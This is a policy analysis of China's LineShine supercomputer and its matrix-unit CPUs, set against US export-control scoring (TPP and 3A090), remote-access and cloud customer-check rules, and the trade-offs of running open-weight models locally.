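Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has more than 200,000 accelerators and draws roughly 300 MW, according to Matsuoka. Even if each accelerator were only as fast as an H100, their combined peak would be 18 times LineShine's, for about seven times the power. Zhang and colleagues list a range of 23% to 55% of peak for language models on Nvidia GPUs. At those rates, Colossus 1 would finish 10²⁵ operations in one to three days and 10²⁶ in 11 to 25 days.

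Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 for about $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, renting accelerators with the same peak performance as LineShine would cost about $69 million a month. A company that can rent GPUs has no reason to build a LineShine for training, but buyers who cannot rent or import enough GPUs may have one.

The world's AI chips together exceed 15 million H100 equivalents, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, so LineShine accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) quotes an official figure of 2,592 exaflops for China's AI computing capacity at the end of September. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, LineShine makes up about 0.4% of it.

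LineShine's arithmetic speed understates how well it could run trained models, because memory bandwidth limits decode. Its processors can together read 181 petabytes per second from HBM, about as much as 54,000 H100s. HBM capacity is the obstacle, since Kimi K2 at 4 bits takes up 500 GB. One copy would need the HBM of at least eight nodes, which would have to exchange data for every token. The whole machine could hold about 2,800 copies. These are hardware limits, not measured speeds, but they suggest that LineShine would be better at serving open-weight models than at training new ones.

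### "Do We Still Need GPUs?"

The supercomputing researchers Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka argue for processors of this kind in a series of 2026 papers titled "Do We Still Need GPUs?". They propose general-purpose CPUs that have matrix units, a small amount of HBM and a larger amount of ordinary memory. Matsuoka, who works at the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, calls LineShine the first large national system to follow this design and lead the TOP500.

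The argument for training without GPUs is that a CPU can also have fast matrix arithmetic and high memory bandwidth, two of the things a GPU adds to a computer. A matrix extension can now supply the arithmetic, and the LX2 has more memory bandwidth than an H100. A CPU with both avoids the drawbacks of a separate accelerator, which requires programs to copy data to it and programmers to write for a second kind of processor, usually through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The LX2 runs the standard Arm instruction set.

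In his report on LineShine, Dongarra emphasizes research that combines AI with simulation. One project on the machine screens 10 trillion candidate drug compounds by alternating quick AI predictions with slow physical simulations, and finished a campaign in 22.6 hours. Another models the whole Earth at a resolution of one kilometre and replaces part of the physics with AI, which reduced the computing required by 62%. Such work switches constantly between matrix arithmetic and ordinary code, and a processor that does both spends less time handing work over. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about preparing data and managing storage.

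The LX2 is less energy-efficient than Nvidia's GPUs at low-precision arithmetic. It does about 0.35 TFLOP/s of BF16 arithmetic per watt, compared with about 1.4 for an H100 and 2.2 for Nvidia's Rubin. Matsuoka concedes LineShine's lower energy efficiency and its small gain on the mixed-precision test, and describes its HBM as generations behind current HBM. He writes that the machine is "not yet evidence of superior AI-inference economics" and thinks it proves only that a country can build such a system without Nvidia.

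Much of this gap reflects how the LX2's designers allocated chip area. They gave each core a full grid for FP64, which language models do not need, and a BF16 rate only four times as high. Nvidia instead quadrupled peak BF16 arithmetic, from 989 TFLOP/s on the H200 of the 2022 Hopper generation to 4,000 on Rubin. It let FP64 fall from 67 to 33 TFLOP/s over the same period. A CPU maker could also add more multipliers for short formats, but they would take up area and power without helping ordinary programs, and the chip would become more like a GPU.

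*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) proposes the reverse, moving scientific computing onto AI chips. Like Kouya's method for Intel's AMX, its method replaces each 64-bit number with small remainders, which it multiplies on a GPU's FP8 units. The extra multiplications add almost no time, because a GPU has ample spare FP8 capacity and would otherwise be waiting for memory. The paper concedes that nobody has yet determined the overhead of converting the numbers, and that overhead decides whether the method is worthwhile.

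If the method works widely, scientists lose their main reason to want FP64 hardware, which weakens the case for a chip like the LX2. But the method would also run on CPU matrix units, and the LX2 has plenty of INT8 throughput for it. GPUs are clearly better for training large language models in the measurements so far. The CPU design makes more sense in research centres where simulation and AI share a machine, and in countries that cannot buy the best accelerators.

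### An unknown designer and factory

The LX2 is a custom part that no other published system uses. Dongarra reports that its designers have not stated its manufacturer or production process. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) also found no official statement of who developed it, but cites a Jon Peddie Research analysis that attributes it to Huawei. Matsuoka also says that Huawei designed the LX2 and that its HBM was made in China.

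The software offers some support for this. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a particle-physics study, used Huawei's BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI for its LineShine runs. Zhou and colleagues used KML, Huawei's mathematics library for its Kunpeng server chips. But Huawei tools would be a natural choice for any Chinese Arm processor, so this evidence is not conclusive.

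The factory that makes the LX2 matters more than its designer, because the factory determines how many China can make. Matsuoka argues that domestic HBM frees China from the global memory shortage that has raised AI hardware prices elsewhere. That advantage depends on how much HBM Chinese firms can produce, and LineShine's 45,360 processors need only about 1.5 petabytes. Matching Colossus 1's peak BF16 throughput would take more than 800,000 LX2s, which would draw about 570 MW, excluding memory, networking and cooling.

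## US export controls on AI chips and how they treat CPUs

The United States requires a licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and a growing list of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and scores each chip mainly by its peak arithmetic speed. BIS designed the rules with GPUs and other accelerators in mind. Matrix extensions have since raised the theoretical peak speed of server CPUs so much that the largest ones score close to the limits, and it is unclear whether the rules cover general-purpose CPUs.

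### The performance score

Advanced chips fall under category 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the category, which gives every chip a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers*

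A multiply-add step counts as two operations, so the first two terms together equal the TOPS or TFLOP/s figure on a datasheet. Multiplying by the bit length makes scores in short and long formats comparable, so 600 TOPS in INT8 and 300 TFLOP/s in BF16 both score 4,800. If the score varies by format, the highest one counts. The calculation uses theoretical peak performance, summed over all the processing units on the chip. BIS assumes this peak is the highest figure the maker advertises.

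The second measure is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type in all recent advanced chips, count towards the area. Together the two measures give these limits:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
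| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

In October 2023, BIS replaced its limit on how fast chips exchange data with one based on density. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the aim was to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 500 square millimetres of logic has a density of 8 and falls under 3A090.a. With 1,000 square millimetres, its density would be 4 and it would fall under 3A090.b. With 3,000 square millimetres, its density would be 1.3 and neither paragraph would apply.

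Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800. Laptop processors fall well below this limit, since an 80 TOPS NPU scores 640. A gaming or desktop chip that scores above 4,800 may still qualify for a licence exception.

### Scores for a Xeon, the LX2 and a GPU

Each Xeon core with AMX can complete 2,048 INT8 operations per clock cycle. For a processor with 128 cores running at 2.0 GHz, this gives

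*128 cores × 2.0 billion cycles per second × 2,048 operations = 524 TOPS*

*524 × 8 bits = a TPP of about 4,190*

BF16 gives the same score, because the core does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Each extra 0.1 GHz adds about 210 points, so the processor passes 4,800 at roughly 2.3 GHz.

The score therefore depends heavily on the clock rate chosen. Kouya's timings, on an older Xeon, implied that a single core ran AMX at about 2.8 GHz. At that speed 128 cores would score about 5,870, although a processor usually has to slow down when every core is busy. Since the regulation uses a theoretical maximum, a Xeon that could not sustain 2.3 GHz in real AMX work might still score above 4,800 based on its advertised clock rate.

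| Processor | Peak speed | TPP | Paragraph, going by the numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9996 at its base clock | 84 TFLOP/s, BF16 (estimate) | 1,340 | none |
| 128-core Xeon at 2.0 GHz | 524 TOPS, INT8 | 4,190 | 3A090.b, if its density is 1.6 or more |
| 128-core Xeon at 2.3 GHz | 603 TOPS, INT8 | 4,820 | 3A090.a |
| LX2 | 960 TOPS, INT8 | 7,680 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 TFLOP/s, BF16 | 15,800 | 3A090.a |
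| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 TFLOP/s, BF16 | at least 64,000 | 3A090.a |

The Rubin score is a minimum because the GPU is also fast in shorter formats, any of which could give a higher TPP.

A score below 4,800 would not by itself keep the Xeon outside the controls. At 4,190, it falls outside 3A090.b only if its logic dies cover more than 2,620 square millimetres, over three times the area of the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At 2.0 GHz each core adds about 33 points, so a 48-core Xeon scores under 1,600 and falls outside every limit, whatever its die area.

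LineShine's LX2 exceeds a TPP of 4,800 only because of its INT8 speed. Its peaks in FP64, FP32 and BF16 all give scores of about 3,850. The LX2's TPP is therefore almost half the H100's, although its BF16 speed, which matters more for training, is only a quarter of the H100's.

TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip generates text. In April 2025 the US government went beyond TPP and required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to score below the limits, and for other chips with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. A CPU with high-bandwidth memory, such as the LX2, would be a natural target for a similar limit, but an ordinary Xeon would not.

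### Does 3A090 include general-purpose CPUs?

Category 3A090 applies to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units", which CPUs plainly have. It may not cover CPUs, though, because they are missing from a note in the regulation that names the types of chip the category includes. The note lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, programmable logic devices and application-specific chips.

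One argument for counting CPUs is that "include" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. The data-centre exemption does not cover a Xeon or an EPYC, since Intel and AMD market both for data centres. A Xeon with AMX also arguably contains something on the list, because each core has a built-in accelerator, the matrix unit.

The opposite argument is that BIS probably left CPUs out on purpose, since it named ten types of chip and was unlikely to overlook the most common processor of all. Another note in the same text mentions chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3" (an ECCN is a US export control category number). Note 3 is the list of chip types, so this wording implies that a chip can fall outside 3A090 by not being on the list. The reference to Note 3 may be a drafting error, though, because BIS inserted a new first note in January 2025, which would have shifted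 the numbering of the others.

The first reading seems stronger, because the opening words fit a CPU and nothing expressly excludes one. But the text allows either reading, and there was little reason to clarify it before AMX. Even AMD's EPYC 9996, which has no matrix unit, scores below every limit at its base clock.

Chip makers normally classify their own products and publish the category numbers so that customers know which export rules apply. They can classify server CPUs under 5A992, a category for mass-market encryption products, because the chips contain encryption instructions. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine categories, including 5A992, for products that meet the 3A090 limits. If Intel listed a top Xeon as 5A992.z, that would mean it thinks 3A090 covers the chip, and a different ending would mean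 it thinks 3A090 does not. BIS could disagree with either classification.

Less powerful chips fall into a separate category that faces only anti-terrorism controls, which restrict sales to a handful of countries. In 2022 this category began at 8 TOPS, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a speed that two Xeon cores with AMX can exceed. BIS has since amended the category.

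The question will matter more once processors with the AI Compute Extensions arrive. If AMD gives each core a full grid of multipliers, a 256-core processor at 2.55 GHz would score about 10,700. If it reuses the vector units instead, the score would stay around 1,340. This choice could also determine whether AMD's largest CPUs need a licence for export to China.

### Where a licence is needed

Whether an exporter needs a licence for a chip that falls under 3A090 depends on the destination and the buyer. BIS changed this part of the rules repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

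In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal restored the earlier licence requirement for certain groups of countries, which include China, Russia, Vietnam and most of Central Asia.

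The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Chips bound for US-headquartered companies there are exempt if the exporter or reseller reports the transactions to BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule further restricts the computing power that foreign data centres may provide to Chinese companies. It now matters to a Malaysian cloud company ordering top-end Xeons whether the controls cover CPUs. The two law firms' summaries mention no change to the TPP or density limits.

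US rules for China itself loosened in one respect in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. Among the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the number US customers receive, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. By April, Nvidia had sold no H200 GPUs to China under this policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government had not let companies buy them, according to Global Times' *Chinese experts call latest US move discriminatory and counterproductive*.

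On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need licences. Some Chinese companies had been buying advanced GPUs legally through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026). One source estimated the total at hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

### Older controls on computers and buyers

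Long before 3A090, the United States controlled exports of fast computers as whole systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the current score for them, Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops. This score counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The LX2's matrix units raise a server's score because they can multiply such numbers, while AMX cannot and adds nothing.

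Other controls depend on who will use the chip, whatever its score. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for items bound for supercomputers in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of FP64 arithmetic within a set volume. LineShine's peak is 27 times that. An American CPU intended for such a machine would need a licence even if 3A090 did not apply to it.

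The United States had already applied this approach to CPUs. In 2015 it refused Intel a licence to supply Xeon chips for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later China took first place with a new machine, TaihuLight, built on Chinese processors.

The Entity List names organisations that need a licence for nearly any American product, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. In 2021 the US government added the Shenzhen centre that runs LineShine. For some listed companies, a designation called Footnote 4 extends the restriction to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed over suspected diversion of AI chips to China but left Footnote 4 off, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked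 on export controls, argued that without it the listing would have almost no effect, because a Taiwanese factory makes most of Nvidia's processors. But a separate rule covers the most advanced chips worldwide, so the omission matters mainly for lower-scoring chips, which would include many server CPUs.

Listed companies could also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

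### CPUs from foreign factories

Most advanced processors are made outside the United States, chiefly by TSMC in Taiwan. US controls still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. BIS kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

A factory cannot always tell what a customer's design is for, so since January 2025 the rules have started from a presumption. If a company that manufactures or packages chips wants to ship an advanced logic chip, the law presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. "Advanced" covers chips from the 16- and 14-nanometre generation onwards, and there is no exception for CPUs. As BIS first wrote the rule, a manufacturer could rebut the presumption in three ways:

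- An approved or authorised chip designer states the chip's TPP and density, and these fall below the limits.
- The manufacturer packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

Chips without high-bandwidth memory get a higher transistor limit: 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The estimated transistor count is the die area multiplied by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors corresponds to a 300-square-millimetre die. Apple's M4 laptop and tablet chip has 28 billion, and a large server CPU has far more.

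The November 2026 rule removed the two transistor-count routes for designers based in China and other restricted countries, or with parent companies there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These designers now generally need approved or authorised status. Only designers from Taiwan and certain countries friendly to the United States can become authorised, so BIS would have to approve a Chinese company individually.

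Suppose a Chinese company designs a server processor with hundreds of Arm cores, each with a matrix unit, and asks a Taiwanese factory to make it. The factory must presume that the processor is an AI chip for data centres. Before November, the company could have ordered a smaller version with fewer than 30 billion transistors without BIS approval, but now it needs approval for that too. Whether 3A090 includes CPUs makes little difference to the company, since it has no way of getting its own figures accepted. A Chinese phone chip with only two matrix units would face the same obstacle if a foreign factory made it.

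The rule also affects countries it does not target. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already approved them. In April, BIS (2026) extended a deadline for authorised status from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

The controls are weaker on enforcement. McGuire said that the gap that let Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy GPUs could also have let them order chips from TSMC, and that the May guidance did not make clear whether BIS was enforcing the factory rule.

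### Memory and chipmaking machines

A Chinese company that cannot use a foreign factory has to rely on a domestic one, and other controls restrict what that factory can buy. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aims are to delay China's advanced AI and hinder its chip industry.

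A memory stack needs a US licence for export to China if it delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Each of the LX2's eight stacks delivers about 500 GB/s in theory, so it would exceed the limit unless it covered at least 250 square millimetres. The rule applies to memory bought separately. When memory and a processor share a package and processing is the main function, the processor's own score determines whether a licence is needed. A Chinese CPU maker would therefore need a licence to import such stacks to put beside its own chip, but it could still use stacks from a Chinese supplier, as Matsuoka believes the LX2's designers did.

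The equipment controls are far more detailed. A January 2025 rule in the Federal Register (2025) covers machines that etch, deposit, implant, clean and inspect chips. Its lithography section shows how BIS draws such a line. Lithography machines print a chip's patterns with light, and the smallest feature they can print is roughly

*0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture of the lens*

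The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens collects. A machine with 193-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 1.35 can print features of about 36 nanometres, which is under the rule's limit of 45. Chip makers get finer patterns from such machines by printing a layer in several passes, which requires the passes to line up closely. The rule therefore also has an alignment criterion, which covers machines accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. More accurate machines fall under an older category. The rule also covers software for designing chips with several passes per layer.

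These controls apply whatever kind of chip the factory makes. Making a Chinese CPU with matrix units takes the same scarce machines as making a Chinese GPU, and a wafer used for one cannot be used for the other.

### What LineShine says about the controls

LineShine can be read as proof that export controls failed. The United States barred China from buying the best GPUs, placed the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List and restricted foreign factories, and the centre still built the world's highest-ranked supercomputer and trained AI models on it. The LX2's TPP of 7,680 is well above the level that BIS would let a foreign company sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* attributes China's recent supercomputers without GPUs largely to the bans. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times go further and argue that restrictions speed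 up China's own industry. LineShine is also significant by BIS's own measure. Its processors total nearly 350 million TPP, while the November rule lets a foreign data centre provide Chinese companies with at most 12 million TPP without a licence, which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The other reading is that the controls pushed China onto a more expensive route at a smaller scale. LineShine's processors match only about 11,000 H100s in BF16 arithmetic, and they draw about 31 megawatts at full power, four times what those GPUs would need. Training on them also took a lot of new software. LineShine gives little sign that the controls failed if their aim was to slow the training of frontier models rather than to keep China off supercomputer rankings.

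Both readings assume that LineShine exists because of the export controls, which is only partly true. China had been building supercomputers on its own processors since TaihuLight, years before the GPU rules. LineShine also spends much of its time on simulations that need FP64 arithmetic, and a GPU built mainly for AI would be poorly suited to that work. The Chinese government has also held back purchases of the H200, although about 11,000 of them would match LineShine's peak BF16 performance.

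The second reading fits the evidence on training better, but LineShine is a small part of that evidence. If Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of GPUs through foreign subsidiaries, as estimated, gaps in enforcement gave them at least ten times as much AI computing power as LineShine did. The number of LX2s that Chinese factories can make in a year would be more informative than the ranking, but neither the designers nor the government has published it.

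Neither reading has much bearing on running models. A Chinese company can run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters on a server CPU that scores below every limit in 3A090, such as AMD's EPYC 9996 at its base clock. The controls on listed companies and supercomputers may still block some buyers, but the score does not stop anyone else from buying the chip.

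## Controls on who can use a model: developer accounts, cloud checks and downloaded weights

Export controls limit who can buy a chip, and companies and governments can limit who uses a model at three other points. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can require an account, monitor what customers do and close the account. A cloud company can check who is renting its computers. A developer can also choose not to publish a model's weights, since anyone with a large enough machine can run the model once they are published.

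Matrix units in CPUs have no effect on controls applied through developer accounts. They raise the question of whether cloud checks cover ordinary servers, and they make published weights slightly easier to use.

### What a developer can see and switch off

When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, customers send in text and get text back. A faster CPU in the customer's computer makes no difference, because the model doesn't run there. The developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or withdraw the service from one person or a whole country.

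IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic then shut off access in the service itself. The letter defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States. IAPS finds it unclear whether that covers letting a foreigner query a model through a website without receiving the weights.

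The developer loses this control when it publishes the weights. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only a developer can take primary responsibility for, and notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot do it. People who have the weights can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still log and refuse requests, but its customers can switch to another host or download the model themselves.

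### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US government proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the plan to two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers for spying or theft and quickly move on to new ones. The second, from October 2023, added the training of large AI models.

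The proposed identity checks would have covered rented CPU machines. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, quotes the definition, which covers any service that offers "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets customers run their own software. The definition includes free trials, shares of a machine and whole physical servers, and it does not mention GPUs. A foreign customer renting a Xeon server to run Kimi K2 would have gone through the same checks as one renting a GPU cluster.

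The cloud company would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP address, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer. It would have kept these records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have needed their own checks.

Some commenters on an earlier draft doubted that this would work, since skilled hackers know how to get around identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Both objections are stronger for CPU machines, because far more companies around the world rent out ordinary servers than large GPU clusters.

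Because an identity check does not show what a customer runs, the proposal would also have required cloud companies to report any deal they knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Reporting depended on the type of model, whatever the hardware, so a large enough training run on CPUs would have counted. Running a finished model on any chip would not have required a report.

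The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not finalised the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to a notice on govinfo, the US government's document site. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but the notice still cites the 2021 order, so BIS could in principle return to the identity checks.

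### Renting what a company cannot buy

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised for years that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company could therefore rent GPUs in Malaysia that it could not legally import. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s this way, which would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

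Congress and BIS have both tried to close this gap, with wording that treats CPUs differently:

| Measure | What it covers | Rented CPU machines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification proposal | Any computing rented by foreign customers | Yes | Not finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Any item under US export jurisdiction | If Commerce chooses | Passed the House |
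| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text | Items on the Commerce Control List | If Commerce chooses | Not passed by the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | Advanced AI chips in overseas data centres | Apparently not | Due to go into the defence bill |
| BIS remote access rule | Chips in 3A090 and related categories | Only if 3A090 covers CPUs | In force since 19 November |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the department decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill mentions no type of chip and sets no minimum amount of computing power.

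A rented CPU server therefore falls within the power the House voted for, although its supporters were thinking of other machines. In the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster of advanced chips already under export control. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that BIS would later decide which items and countries to cover, and could keep the list narrow.

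The Senate text applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled goods, and to users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It could still cover server CPUs, because makers can classify them in a mass-market encryption category that is on the list. The text also covers only infrastructure services, meaning rented machines on which customers install their own software. IAPS wants it to include managed platforms, since a company can train a model on one without handling the machines.

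The House text appears to go further and cover finished software that people use over the internet. IAPS points out that this could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. A bill written about rented chips would then also give the government some control over developers' accounts.

The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own remote access provisions, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the provisions are likely to become law. A milder proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according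 to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

BIS issued a rule in November without waiting for Congress. It requires a licence for listed chips that go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do this. Opponents could use that earlier support to challenge the rule in court.

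The rule has little effect on CPUs. If 3A090 covers them, reaching the limit would take about 2,860 of the 128-core Xeons that score 4,190 each. AMD's EPYC 9996 scores below every limit at its base clock, so a Chinese company could rent any number of these chips abroad.

Customer checks have nevertheless returned in a narrower form. National Law Review reports that BIS expects sellers of listed chips to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre will not supply the information, the seller must resolve the matter before going ahead. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has added its own condition and will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A CPU maker would find that condition hard to enforce, because its chips go into almost every kind of data centre.

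Cloud companies already hold much of the information a regulator would want. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), they record the type of accelerator, hours of use, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. But these records don't cover machines that companies own themselves, and nobody combines them across providers, so a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several others. The records would also reveal less about AI on CPUs, because a rented CPU server could be running a language model, an online shop or a database, whereas renting a hundred GPUs suggests AI work.

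### How far behind downloaded models are

A closed developer can deny people a capability only until an open-weight model catches up. Matsuoka argued in July 2026 that this has effectively happened for most everyday work. GLM-5.2 matches or exceeds the leading closed models on tests of long coding and agent tasks, at about a sixth of the price. Matsuoka expects closed models to stay ahead in the most demanding work, such as new science and engineering.

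Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. Training a frontier model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 by Matsuoka's estimate, while bringing an open-weight model up to the level of the previous frontier costs tens of millions and is getting cheaper. How long open-weight models take to catch up matters a great deal in cybersecurity. Closed developers refuse to help with attacks, which gives software makers time to fix the weaknesses their models can find before a downloadable model can find them too.

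The strongest open-weight models are too large for most computers. The table compares a high-end gaming GPU, the largest Mac that Apple sold in 2025 and a server with one CPU and twelve memory channels. The last column is the theoretical limit for one user of GLM-5.2:

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest model at 4 bits | GLM-5.2, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about 60 billion parameters | does not fit |
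| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | about 1 trillion | 41 |
| Server with one CPU | 1,536 GB | 614 GB/s | about 3 trillion | 31 |

A gaming GPU is the fastest of the three for any model that fits in its memory, but holding GLM-5.2 would take twelve of them. The Mac can hold GLM-5.2 and write answers faster than the server. Matsuoka also reports that heavy compression lets workstations whose processors share one large memory run GLM-5.2. An individual with enough money could therefore run a strong open-weight model at home without a server CPU.

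The server's advantage is its memory capacity. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 TB at 4-bit precision, more than any single Mac or gaming GPU can hold, so running it takes a large server, a group of Macs or a rack of GPUs.

That advantage comes from memory sockets, which servers had long before matrix units. For GLM-5.2, a matrix unit shortens the wait after a 10,000-token prompt from about three minutes to 20 to 40 seconds. This makes a downloaded model more pleasant to use, but anyone willing to wait three minutes could already use it. In phones and laptops, matrix units speed up models of a few billion parameters, which are much weaker than the largest open-weight models.

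The marginal effect is probably largest for organisations that already own suitable servers and would not have bought GPUs. It is small for a determined individual, who could rent a GPU by the hour instead. It is also small for large-scale misuse, because a CPU server is too slow to run hundreds of AI agents at once. That takes many accelerators, and cloud checks can catch bulk rentals.

### The case for and against local use

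People who run a model on their own machine do not have to show their questions to anyone. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, and a journalist can work on leaked documents without sending them to a company that might receive a court order. A downloaded model also keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it, whereas Anthropic's customers abroad could lose Fable 5 because of a letter between the US government and Anthropic.

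For governments, this is about independence from a few American suppliers. Matsuoka argues that open weights are not enough and that a country also needs to own and operate the computers, because the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the data is stored abroad. Server CPUs make that easier, since most public institutions already have some and can buy them from several makers.

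The drawback is that nobody can refuse a request to a local model. Nobody else keeps a log either, so a fraudster gets the same privacy as the journalist, and investigators cannot ask a provider who planned an attack or what help the model gave. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can change or withdraw it that day, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

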